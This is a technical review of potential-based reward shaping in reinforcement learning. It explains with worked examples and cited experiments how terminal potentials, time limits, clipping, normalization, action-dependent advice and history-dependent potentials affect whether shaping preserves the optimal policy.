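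*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps the boundary term by allowing nonzero terminal potentials. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping shifts the return of every episode from the same start by the same amount, so an agent that has not yet found the goal can't tell from its returns which failed attempts came closer. Nonzero terminal potentials preserve this information but may change the optimal policy.

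Grześ describes a case where the bias is only temporary. R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, treats any action it has rarely tried as leading to a state of the highest possible value. Its plans stop at these unknown states, so their potentials act as boundary terms and can direct exploration toward the more promising unknown states. Grześ proves that R-max stays optimistic if these potentials are not negative and true terminal states have potential zero once they are known. When an unknown state becomes known, plans can continue through it and its potential cancels.

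### Time limits

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps even though the task could continue. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls this truncation and reserves the word termination for episodes that end because the agent has reached a certain state, usually success or failure. No further reward is possible after termination, so the learner should value what follows at 0. If the episode was truncated, the learner should use its own estimate of the last state's value, as if the episode had continued.

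They give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line so fast that it would crash a moment later, but if it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

The correct way to handle a time limit depends on the task, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains, and the value after the limit is 0. If the limit only restarts training from varied states, the learner should still use its value estimate for the state where the episode stopped.

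They tested this on a small grid with rewards of 50 and 20 for reaching two goals, a penalty of 1 per move and three steps per episode. A standard Q-learning agent always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. An agent that knew the remaining time stayed put when it could not reach a goal, and an agent that continued from its estimates headed for the more valuable goal. In another experiment, agents that continued from their estimates learned to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, hop for a million steps after training on episodes of only a few hundred.

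These experiments did not use potentials, but a shaped learner has to match the potential of an episode's last state, s_T, to the value it uses for that state. Shaping changes the value the learner estimates from V to V − Φ. If the learner uses its estimate for s_T, the discounted estimate includes −γΦ(s_T), which cancels the γΦ(s_T) in the shaping term, so the potential has to keep its usual value. If the learner uses a value of 0 instead, nothing cancels γΦ(s_T), so the potential has to be 0 as well.

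The table shows this for the three-state example, in which time runs out just as the agent moves from A to B. Here Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and the shaped value of B is −1. Adding Φ(A) back to the learning target gives the task return that the target implies for the move. That return should be 0.9 if the task continues and 0 if it really ends there.

| Value used after the limit | Potential used for B | Learning target | Implied task return | Correct for |
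|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the learner's estimate) | 2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | A task that continues |
| −1 (the learner's estimate) | 0 | −1.9 | −0.9 | Neither |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | A task that ends at the limit |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Neither |

Keeping the potential but dropping the value when time runs out causes an error of γΦ(B) = 1.8, which rewards the agent for being in a promising state. The opposite mismatch, keeping the value but dropping the potential, causes an error of the same size that penalizes the agent instead.

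Grześ says the potential should be zero at step limits too, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This is correct for a learner that treats the limit as the end of the task, but one that continues from its value estimate at the limit should keep the potential.

The program also has to evaluate the potential at the right state. Training programs often store many episodes one after another in a single buffer. The documentation of *rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing returns on graphics processors, warns that after a truncated step the next stored value belongs to a new episode, so the program has to supply the continuation value separately. It has to supply Φ(s') separately too, because code that reads it from the next entry would use the starting state of the new episode.

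### Adding a constant to the potential

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the potential of every nonterminal state. The reward for a move between two such states changes by γc − c, and the reward for the final move changes by −c. The discounted sum of these changes is −c for an episode of any length, so the optimal policy stays the same.

Müller and Kudenko use c = b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every ordinary move and b/(1 − γ) to the reward for the final one. The final amount equals the value of receiving b on every step forever, so an agent gains nothing by finishing early or late.

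The terminal potential has to stay at zero. If we add 2 to all three potentials in the pit example, including the pit's, then entering the pit from B is worth −1 + 0.9·2 − 4 = −3.2 and shuttling is worth −4, so the agent enters the pit.

The shift still affects learning because of the learner's starting values. If every entry in a Q-learning table starts at Q₀, the first update raises an entry only if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. An action whose entry rises then has a higher value than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it. Müller and Kudenko choose b so that the first update raises the entry exactly when the original shaping term is positive. If the usual task reward per step is r, this gives b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

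Even with an ideal potential, learning depends on the agent's starting values. With the optimal value function as the potential on a 25×25 grid, agents with starting values of 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while those with starting values at or very near 0 converged.

They then tested the shift on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner, with γ = 0.95 and at most 250 steps per episode. The potential was based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values.

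When every step had a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that worked, but some runs converged quickly and others did not converge. With starting values of 0, the formula gives b = 1 and c = −20, so the shift adds 20 to the reward for any final move, including one that is final only because the episode timed out. Some agents kept returning to squares where an earlier episode had timed out, because they could not observe the time and attributed the added reward to the square.

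Müller and Kudenko also tested DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and the potential was higher when the pole was more upright. Agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than unshaped agents and reached a better policy, while agents with positive b scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent receives a reward of -1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and those with b = 1, which offsets the -1 reward per step, did best.

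The level of the potential also determines how much progress the agent must make for the shaping term to be positive. With γ = 0.9, a move from potential 2 to 2.2 gives 0.9·2.2 − 2 = −0.02, so the agent is slightly penalized for moving in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem in all three experiments by using 32^Φ(s) in place of Φ(s). Before any shift, the sign of the shaping term with this replacement depends only on the difference between the two original potentials.

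### Clipping

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This keeps single updates from becoming too large, but it can prevent the shaping terms from canceling.

The three-state example has Φ(A) = 10, Φ(B) = 20, a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.9. The table shows its combined reward (task reward plus shaping term) before and after clipping to the range from −1 to 1.

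| Move | Combined reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9·20 − 10 = 8 | 1 |
| B to A | 0.9·10 − 20 = −11 | −1 |
| B to G | 10 − 20 = −10 | −1 |

Before clipping, an agent that starts in A and goes straight to the goal gets a return of 8 − 0.9·10 = −1, and one that loops forever gets −10. After clipping, going straight to the goal gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Looping gives 0.1 on the first round trip, and each later round trip adds 0.81 times as much as the one before, for a total of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Looping now has the higher return because the penalty for a step back is no larger than the reward for a step forward, and the penalty comes later, so it is discounted more.

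The same code may work on one task and fail on another. With the original potentials of 1 and 2 and a goal reward of 1, only the move from B to A has a shaped reward outside the clipping range, at −1.1. Finishing is still the best choice after clipping changes that reward to −1.

To keep the guarantee, a program can clip the task reward first and then add the shaping term. The agent then learns the best policy for the clipped task. The program can also clip the potential, since any function of the state is allowed as long as terminal states stay at zero. If the combined reward has to fit the range, dividing everything by a fixed number is safe. Dividing by 20 turns the three rewards above into 0.4, −0.55 and −0.5, and finishing is still better than looping.

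### Normalization

Normalization usually means subtracting the average from a set of rewards and dividing by their standard deviation. Dividing by a fixed positive number doesn't affect the optimal policy, but many programs divide by a running estimate that changes during training. Suppose the agent enters a state with potential 20 while the divisor is 10. Shaping adds 0.9·20/10 = 1.8 for entering the state. If the divisor has fallen to 9 by the next step, shaping subtracts a discounted 0.9·20/9 = 2 for leaving it, so a residual of −0.2 remains. Keeping the divisor fixed for a whole batch of episodes removes this residual.

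Bahrpeyma adds that normalizing the combined reward can change the weight of the shaping term relative to the task reward, and suggests monitoring the two separately. Dividing only the shaping term by a fixed number keeps the policy invariance guarantee, because it is the same as dividing the potential by that number.

Subtracting the average is more dangerous, because it shifts the reward by the same amount at every step until the episode ends. If the average is positive, this lowers the reward for each step and favors short episodes, and if it is negative, it raises the reward and favors long ones. Müller and Kudenko point out that this constant can change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states. It makes no difference if all episodes have the same length.

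Shaping can make the average reward negative even when the agent is doing well. Suppose that Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 4 in the three-state example, with a goal reward of 1. An agent that always goes straight from A to the goal receives 1.6 and then −3, an average of −0.7. Subtracting this average adds 0.7 to every step. From B, finishing is then worth −2.3 and looping forever is worth −4 + 0.7/0.1 = 3, so the agent learns to loop. Its average reward rises to −0.3, but looping is still better after subtracting the new average, since it is worth −1 and finishing is worth −2.7.

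Programs that train language models to reason often normalize returns within a group, as GRPO does. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average return from each response's return and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the potential is zero at the end of every response, shaping changes every return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. Subtracting the average removes this constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the scores are the same as without shaping and the potential neither harms nor helps learning. If the final potentials differ between responses, the differences stay in the scores.

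The result is different if the program normalizes each step's reward before adding the steps up. Suppose a group has two responses to a prompt with a potential of 2, and there is no discounting. A correct response of 2 steps has a return of 1 − 2 = −1, and a wrong response of 10 steps has a return of 0 − 2 = −2. The average reward over all 12 steps is −3/12 = −0.25. Subtracting this average from every step changes the correct response's return to −1 + 2·0.25 = −0.5 and the wrong one's to −2 + 10·0.25 = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change their order, so training favors the wrong answer.

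Without shaping, the same procedure would still have ranked the correct response first. The constant −2 reverses the order because dividing it over more steps gives the long response a better average per step. With a potential between 0 and 1, such as the chance of success, the order can't reverse in a group of two, but the longer of two wrong responses still gets the higher score if the average step reward is negative.

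## Potentials that depend on the action

A demonstration records what somebody did in each state, and advice usually recommends one action over another. The natural way to turn either into a potential is to score state-action pairs, Φ(s, a). But the proof of policy invariance requires shaping to subtract the same amount from the value of every action in a state, and Φ(s, a) can subtract more from one action than from another.

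*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls advice uniform if all actions in a state have the same potential, and nonuniform otherwise. Uniform advice is therefore a state potential. Nonuniform advice lets designers favor some actions in a state without judging which states are good. In the Mountain Car task, for example, a good rule is to push in the direction the car is already moving, which builds momentum. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) gave such pushes a potential of 1 and all other actions a potential of 0.

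### Look-ahead advice

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the difference form to potentials of this kind in 2003. Their look-ahead advice is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action that the agent takes next, in s'. The terms still telescope. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the shaping terms of a run that begins with action a in state s add up to −Φ(s, a), and therefore

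Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

Suppose a state has two actions that both end the episode, and the advice correctly favors the better one.

| Action | Q | Φ | Q' = Q − Φ | Q' + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Worse action | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q' takes the worse action, even though the advice favored the better one. If the advice had wrongly favored the worse action, the shaped values would be 1.0 and 0.3, and the agent would choose correctly. The agent chooses wrongly whenever the better action's potential exceeds the other's by more than the difference between their unshaped values, which is 0.2 here.

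Advice works backwards in this way because the agent receives the credit for an advised action one step before taking it. The credit, γΦ(s', a'), is part of the reward for the move into s'. When the agent then chooses an action in s', only the deduction for that action is still to come.

An uncorrected learner may also fail to settle on any policy. In the three-state example, suppose the only nonzero potential is 0.5 for moving from B to G. While the agent goes straight to the goal, that move has a shaped value of 0.5 and the detour through A has 0.81, so the agent switches to the detour. But an agent that always takes the detour never reaches the goal, so the detour's value falls toward 0 and going to the goal becomes better again. The two moves have equal shaped values when the agent goes from B to the goal about 23% of the time. Its expected return from B is then 0.62 instead of 1.

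*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the remedy: the agent must add the potential back when choosing, taking the action with the highest Q'(s, a) + Φ(s, a). This sum equals the original Q, as the last column of the table shows. Adding back a state potential would not change which action scores highest, so programs written for state potentials usually omit this step.

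The correction is still necessary after training. If someone saves the table of Q' values and discards the potential, the agent takes the worse action. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, likewise note that the potential has to be removed from the final action values. They also prove that shaping can favor some actions over others without changing the optimal policies, as long as every optimal action stays optimal and every other action keeps a lower value. In the table, a potential of 0.1 for the better action would have been harmless even without the correction. But to rely on this, a designer has to know roughly how far apart the action values are.

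With the correction, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values also holds for look-ahead advice: the learner behaves like an unshaped one whose table entries each start higher by Φ(s, a). The advised action then starts with the highest value in its state, so the agent follows the advice on its first choice there. An uncorrected learner that starts from a table of zeros gets no guidance on that choice.

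Q-learning values the next state s' by its best action, but the agent may explore by taking a different one. The program has to use the same action a' in the potential and in the value estimate, namely the action with the highest Q' + Φ in s'. If it uses the exploratory action in the potential alone, the learning target is off by γ times the difference between the two actions' potentials.

### Look-back advice

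The second form, look-back advice, is

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here the agent receives the credit for an action when it takes the action, and the deduction one step later. From step t onward, the shaping terms add up to −γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). This amount depends only on the previous state and action, so it is the same for every action available at step t, and a learner that uses complete returns needs no correction.

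Look-back advice is the original difference form applied to a larger state that includes the previous state and action. The potential of this larger state is Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ. The 1999 theorem covers this larger problem, so its other premises apply there too.

One requirement is that the potential must be zero when the episode ends. The deduction for the last action would arrive one step after the end, so the agent never receives it. In the example with two final actions, suppose the advice wrongly gives 0.5 to the worse one. The better action is then worth 1.0 and the worse one 1.3, so the agent takes the worse one. To prevent this, the program must leave out Φ(sₜ, aₜ) on the move that ends the episode.

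The learner also has to observe the larger state. Suppose that both actions lead to the same nonterminal state, with immediate rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and no rewards afterwards, and that the advice again adds 0.5 to the worse action. The complete returns are correct because the next step subtracts the 0.5. But a one-step learner uses a single estimate for the next state, which averages over both ways of reaching it. The subtraction therefore lowers both actions' values equally, while only the worse action receives the added 0.5, so the learner prefers the worse action by 1.3 to 1.0 before the shared deduction. If the learner also receives the previous action's potential as an input, it can distinguish the two cases and the bias disappears.

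### Potentials from demonstrations

Demonstrations are rarely perfect, which is the main argument for using them in a potential. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti, 2020) compares this with the common practice of penalizing an agent for departing from the demonstrated actions. Such a penalty keeps pulling the agent toward the demonstrator's mistakes unless the designer phases it out, which requires deciding how quickly to do so. If the demonstrator acted in two ways in the same state, the penalty may also push the agent toward their average, which could be worse than either. A potential with the right correction avoids the permanent pull toward the demonstrator's mistakes without a phase-out schedule.

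The simplest demonstration-based potential measures similarity to the demonstrations. In Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (2015), the potential of a state and action is high if the demonstrator took that action in a similar state, and it decreases as a Gaussian function of the distance between the two states.

In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Suay, Brys and colleagues tested this method against two of their own. Both use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior. The static version uses the inferred reward as the potential. This reward is a weighted sum of state features, so the potential doesn't depend on the action and needs no correction. The dynamic version learns a second table of action values from the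 inferred reward and uses that table as a changing potential Φ(s, a). This is a form of dynamic potential-based advice, which Behboudian and colleagues later showed can change the optimal policy.

The maze in their experiments gave a reward of −1 per step, −10 for hitting a wall and 10 for reaching the exit. The ten demonstrations took longer routes than necessary. The other task was a version of Super Mario. The table gives average scores over 25 runs of 150 episodes in the maze and 10 runs of 20,000 episodes in Mario.

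| Learner | Input to Φ | Maze, first episode | Maze, last episode | Mario, first episode | Mario, last episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | none | −3,730 | −223 | −425 | 1,410 |
| Similarity to demonstrations | state and action | −324 | −186 | 130 | 1,268 |
| Inferred reward, static | state | −7,973 | −166 | −44 | 1,432 |
| Inferred reward, dynamic | state and action | −3,494 | −268 | −391 | 1,399 |
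| Human demonstrator | | −328 | −328 | 1,224 | 1,224 |

All the learners eventually outperformed the demonstrator, so the imperfect demonstrations did not cap their performance. Their final scores in the maze did not differ statistically significantly. The potentials mostly affected how quickly the learners improved. In Mario, the dynamic version overtook the demonstrator after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 11,000 for the unshaped learner and 12,000 for the similarity method. In the maze, the static version had the worst start but was the first to overtake the demonstrator, after 90 episodes, while the unshaped learner needed 110.

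In Mario, the similarity method finished at 1,268 points, close to the demonstrator's score. It finished below the unshaped learner, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Suay and colleagues think the method stayed close to the demonstrator because it rewards the agent for acting like the demonstrator, and they expect the agent to catch up with the unshaped learner eventually.

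It is less clear whether Suay and colleagues' version of the similarity method included the correction. They write that potentials over states and actions preserve policy invariance, but they don't mention adding Φ(s, a) back. However, they also describe the method as initializing the action values, which has the same effect as corrected advice. The first-episode scores fit that description, because an agent that starts out near the demonstrator's level in the maze is following the demonstrated actions, and an uncorrected agent would tend to avoid them.

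*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015), an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, found a similar tradeoff in three simpler control tasks. A potential based on Gaussian similarity sped up learning because it captured local detail, while one from inverse reinforcement learning could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

Wu and colleagues extended action-dependent potentials to robots with continuous states and actions. Before the agent starts to learn, they train a generative model on the demonstrated state-action pairs. One version uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates the probability density p(s, a) of a pair. The potential is then c·log(p(s, a) + ε), where c sets the strength of the advice and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The other version uses the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, which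 is trained to give real demonstrations higher scores than artificial ones.

They state that the shaped problem generally has a different optimal policy, and that the agent recovers the original one by maximizing Q' + Φ. Their learner is TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. Its critic network estimates action values, and its actor network learns to output the action with the highest estimated value. To apply the correction, the actor must instead maximize the sum of the critic's estimate and the potential.

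Wu and colleagues report that the method does not bias the agent even when demonstrations are suboptimal or noisy, and they tested it in simulations and on a robot arm with seven joints. They say this requires an accurate critic and an actor that finds the maximum. The critic's accuracy is hard to achieve when the potential is based on log-probability. If c is 1 and ε is one in a million, an action with density 1 has a potential 13.8 higher than one with density 0. The critic has to learn an equally large difference in the opposite direction, and a 2% error in that difference would leave a bias of about 0.28, enough to reverse the choice between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8.

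### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so the agent may never maximize Q', the step where the program could add Φ. They can also learn policies that deliberately randomize, which always choosing the action with the highest Q' + Φ cannot recover. Xiao and colleagues worked out the correction for these methods.

A policy-gradient update changes the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Subtracting Φ(s, a) from the returns changes the average update, whereas subtracting the same Φ(s) for every action in a state does not, because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all fall together. Suppose an agent takes the two actions from the first table with equal probability, and a separate parameter sets the preference for each. The gradient for the better action is 0.25·(1.0 − 0.8) = 0.05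 without shaping, but 0.25·(0.5 − 0.8) = −0.075 with uncorrected look-ahead advice, so training with the advice makes the better action less likely.

The correction adds Φ(s, a) to the return in the update. In REINFORCE, which waits until the end of an episode and uses the complete return, this leaves the advice with no influence. The shaping terms telescope to −Φ(s, a) and a boundary term, and removing both leaves the original return.

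The advice survives in an actor-critic method that updates after every step. Here the critic estimates the value V' of each state in the shaped problem, and it learns from the full shaping term. Only the actor's update receives the extra Φ(s, a), so the actor estimates the return of an action as

r + γΦ(s', a') + γV'(s').

Once the critic is accurate, V'(s') is lower than the original value by the average potential of the actions taken in s', and the advice cancels on average. Until then, the advice still draws the agent toward states where it then takes advised actions. The trained actor can run without the potential because the correction was applied during training.

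Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a critic that is linear in its features, the gradient of the original task return at the point where training converges is at most a constant times the critic's error. With a perfect critic, the agent therefore ends at a policy that small changes don't improve, but not necessarily the best one. In their Mountain Car experiment, each push reduced the reward, and many agents learned to sit still at the bottom of the valley.

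They ran ten trials of each method on that task. The share of agents that learned to reach the goal was 10% without advice, 20% with a state potential, 40% with look-ahead advice and 100% with look-back advice. In a gridworld where the agent had to jump over a puddle, agents with look-back advice converged after 25 episodes, compared with 125 without advice. Look-ahead advice helped in the first few episodes but did not lead to earlier convergence. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it can mislead the agent because it depends on the next action, which may be poor.

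For look-back advice, they prove that the deduction for the previous action averages out of the actor's update, so the actor needs no correction. But their critic takes only the current state as input, so its value for the next state can mix deductions that belong to different actions. Their algorithm also leaves the final action's potential in the return. This has little effect in Mountain Car, where the potential is at most 1 and the goal reward is 100. The advice was helpful in both tasks, so a lasting bias toward it would also have raised the success rate. A test with bad advice would show whether the agent can overcome it.

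### State-only potentials

A designer can avoid the correction by using a potential that depends only on the state. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2022) shows that this can work with a single imperfect demonstration. At each step, the agent observes its own state and a goal, which is the state the demonstrator reached at the next step. The potential is minus the distance between the two. Since the goal is part of what the agent observes, the original theorem applies. The paper also proves that adding goals to the state does no harm, because the task reward does not depend on them. In gridworlds with sparse rewards, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and consistently reached the optimal policy even when the demonstration was suboptimal.

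The method needs only a record of the demonstrator's states. This helps when a person demonstrates a task for a robot with a different body, because the person's actions may have no equivalent among the robot's.

A state potential loses the comparison between actions. In the first example, using the average of the two potentials, 0.25, as Φ(s) lowers the action values from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.75 and 0.55. This keeps them in the right order but gives the agent no guidance on which action to try first. The potentials of the next states can provide some guidance, but only if the two actions lead to different states.

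Some advice cannot be expressed as a state potential. An example is advice to always drive clockwise on a circular track. A state potential favors the clockwise move in every position only if the next position clockwise always has a higher potential than the next one counterclockwise. The potential would then rise with every two positions the agent moves clockwise, which is impossible because moving in steps of two eventually brings the agent back to its starting position. A potential that also depends on the action, Φ(s, a), can express this advice by assigning 1 to the clockwise move and 0 to the counterclockwise move in every position.

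In Xiao and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment, only 20% of agents with a state potential reached the goal, but some of the difference between state and action advice may come from a poor choice of state potential rather than from this loss. The potential rose with the car's horizontal position, which discouraged the agent from backing up to gain momentum. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed instead in their version of the task, and their agents solved it reliably when the level of the potential was right.

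## Potentials that depend on history

The current state doesn't always show how much progress the agent has made. An agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office may walk down the same corridor with and without the coffee, but it is closer to finishing when it has the coffee. Designers therefore use potentials that count completed subgoals, track the current step of a plan or summarize earlier observations. A potential computed by a language model also depends on history if the prompt contains the agent's past steps. The guarantee carries over to these potentials, but a one-step learner also needs the information about the past that the potential uses as part of its input.

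### Telescoping over histories

Let hₜ be the history of a run up to step t, meaning all the states, actions and rewards so far, and let Φ be any function of it. The shaping term is

F = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ),

and over T steps the discounted terms add up to

γ^T Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀).

The cancellation works as before, and the potential still has to be zero when the episode ends. A count of completed subgoals is usually highest then, so the program has to replace it with zero.

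Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to let people without technical training guide an agent. By the same telescoping argument as for a state potential, they conclude that

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(h),

where h is the history that ends in s, so the best action stays the same.

Their potential is Φ(h) = η·c(h), where c(h) is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the prescribed order and η is the increase for each one. Ten volunteers each chose two subgoals for two navigation tasks: a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, and a pinball table with obstacles. For a third task, in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere, five volunteers wrote down how they would teach the behavior to a child. All five gave the same subgoals, first reaching a position for grasping the object and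 then grasping it.

Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with random subgoals, no shaping, and a naive state potential that equals η in subgoal states and 0 elsewhere. The table gives average results, and lower numbers are better in the first three rows.

| Measure | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Naive potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, episodes until the agent needs under 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
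| Pinball, episodes until the agent needs under 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm, training epochs until 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |
| Robot arm, final success rate | 73% | 53% | 63% | 51% |

Human subgoals had the best average in every row, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. In pinball, human and random subgoals were significantly faster than no shaping. In the four rooms, only the naive potential differed significantly from the rest. With the robot arm, human subgoals were significantly faster than random ones, but not significantly faster than no shaping. Random subgoals may have done well in the four rooms because about 65% of them lay on an optimal path.

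The naive potential is a function of the state, so the 1999 theorem covers it, yet agents in the four rooms still needed an average of 552 steps at the end of training, compared with 19 for human subgoals. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that this is because the naive potential acts like higher starting values at the subgoals alone. An agent that strongly favors high values may then stay at a subgoal until its slow updates lower them. The count remains high after the agent leaves a subgoal, so it doesn't give the agent this reason to stay.

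### When the learner cannot see the subgoal

The left side of Okudo and Yamada's equation depends only on the state, but the right side depends on the whole history. If the agent can reach a state by two routes with different potentials, the equation gives two values for the same table entry. This is a problem for an ordinary Q-learning or Sarsa table, which has only one entry per state and action, but not for a learner that stores a separate value for each history.

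Suppose an agent can take either of two routes from its starting state to a state X, and from X it always moves to the goal. One route passes a subgoal, which raises the potential from 0 to 1, and the other passes an ordinary state, which leaves the potential at 0. Both routes take the same number of steps, the potential returns to 0 at the goal, and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore discounting. The learner observes the state but not whether the agent has passed the subgoal. Let p be the share of visits to X that come by the subgoal route.

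| Shaping | Subgoal route | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| Before X | 1 | 0 |
| From X to the goal | −1 | 0 |
| True total | 0 | 0 |
| Learner's estimate from X to the goal | −p | −p |
| Learner's total | 1 − p | −p |

Shaping adds nothing to the true return of either route. But as with look-back advice, a one-step learner averages the deduction over all visits to X, so it subtracts p from both routes. Only the subgoal route gets the credit of 1, so the learner overvalues it by 1 relative to the other route, whatever the value of p. If the subgoal route earns 0.5 less task reward, the learner still prefers it by 0.5.

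More training doesn't correct the error. Once the agent always takes the subgoal route, p is 1 and the learner's total for that route is 0, which is correct. Its total for the other route is −1, which is too low, but the agent no longer takes that route. With discounting, the false advantage is γ² because X is two steps from the start, so at γ = 0.99 it is still 0.98.

A learner that uses complete returns does not have this bias, because each return includes both the credit and the later deduction. If X offered a choice of actions, the deduction would not favor any of them, because a policy that can't see the subgoal takes each action equally often with and without it, so the average deduction is the same for every action. This requires returns from the current policy, since data from older policies may mix the two cases in different proportions.

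Many algorithms combine the two approaches through a parameter λ, which runs from 0 for one-step learning to 1 for complete returns. In this example the false advantage is 1 − λ, because the learner gives weight 1 − λ to its estimate at X and weight λ to the rewards that followed. A common setting of 0.95 reduces the advantage to 0.05.

The same thing happens whenever a learner's observations leave out something relevant. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, show that one-step learning then solves a different problem, an MDP that treats each observation as a state and averages over the hidden situations behind it. In one of their examples, a color at the start of a maze indicates which way the agent should turn at a junction much later. In the averaged problem, each turn leads to the reward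 half the time, although in any given run only one turn does. They prove that value estimates computed with different values of λ agree exactly in every MDP but almost always differ in a broad class of problems with hidden information.

Okudo and Yamada's Sarsa learner stored its values by grid square, and they don't mention giving it the subgoal count, so this bias may have been present in the four rooms. It would have been hard to notice because the false advantage was smaller than the reward lost to a detour. The goal was worth 1, γ was 0.99 and η was 0.01, so one subgoal could create a false advantage of about 0.01. A detour on a grid takes at least two extra steps, and each reduces the discounted reward by nearly 0.01. When they tried η = 1 in the four rooms, performance got worse. A potential that large could have drawn the agent into detours, but it could also have just slowed learning.

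### Adding the memory to the state

The remedy is to add the history that the potential depends on to the learner's state. In the example, X becomes two states, one for arriving with the subgoal and one for arriving without it. The learner then estimates a deduction of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and both routes total 0. The 1999 theorem applies because the potential now depends only on the enlarged state. As with the goals in D-Shape, adding this information leaves the best task return unchanged if the information affects neither the task reward nor the transitions.

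The learner needs only enough of the history to compute the potential and to update the memory after each step. For subgoals in a fixed order, the number completed is enough, and for a fixed plan, the current step is enough. If the agent may complete the subgoals in any order, the memory has to list the completed ones, because a count doesn't show which remain. Each subgoal can then double the size of a table.

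Other gaps in what the learner observes can remain. If the potential depends only on the observation, the shaping reward has the difference form in the averaged problem that Allen and colleagues describe, and for any given policy it lowers the estimated values of all actions for that observation by the same amount. A one-step learner may still learn a poor policy because other information is missing, but shaping doesn't add to the error.

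A reward machine provides this kind of memory in a form a program can use directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Reward Machines* as a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur. For the coffee task, the machine starts in one state, moves to another when the agent picks up the coffee, and ends with a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. If the agent breaks a decoration by stepping on it, the machine ends without a reward. Here the task reward itself depends on the past, since reaching the office without coffee gives no reward. The agent therefore has to choose its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state, and the problem over these pairs of states is an ordinary MDP.

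Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive potentials from the machine by solving it as a small decision problem. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the machine state before the pickup has value 0.9 and the state after it has value 1. With these values as potentials, picking up the coffee gives a reward of 0.9·1 − 0.9 = 0, and delivering it gives 1 − 1 = 0, including the task reward. A step that doesn't change the machine state gives −0.09 before the pickup and −0.1 afterwards. The method can't handle every potential, because a machine with finitely many states can't, for example, count visits to a square without limit.

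### Beliefs about hidden states

In a POMDP, which is an MDP with hidden states, the agent can keep a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and update it after every observation. The belief summarizes the relevant history. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, proposed potentials over beliefs for agents that plan while they act. The potential can be the average of a state potential under the belief, a measure of how certain the belief is, or a preference for reaching some beliefs before others. The planner already treats beliefs as its states, so the potential depends only on the planner's state.

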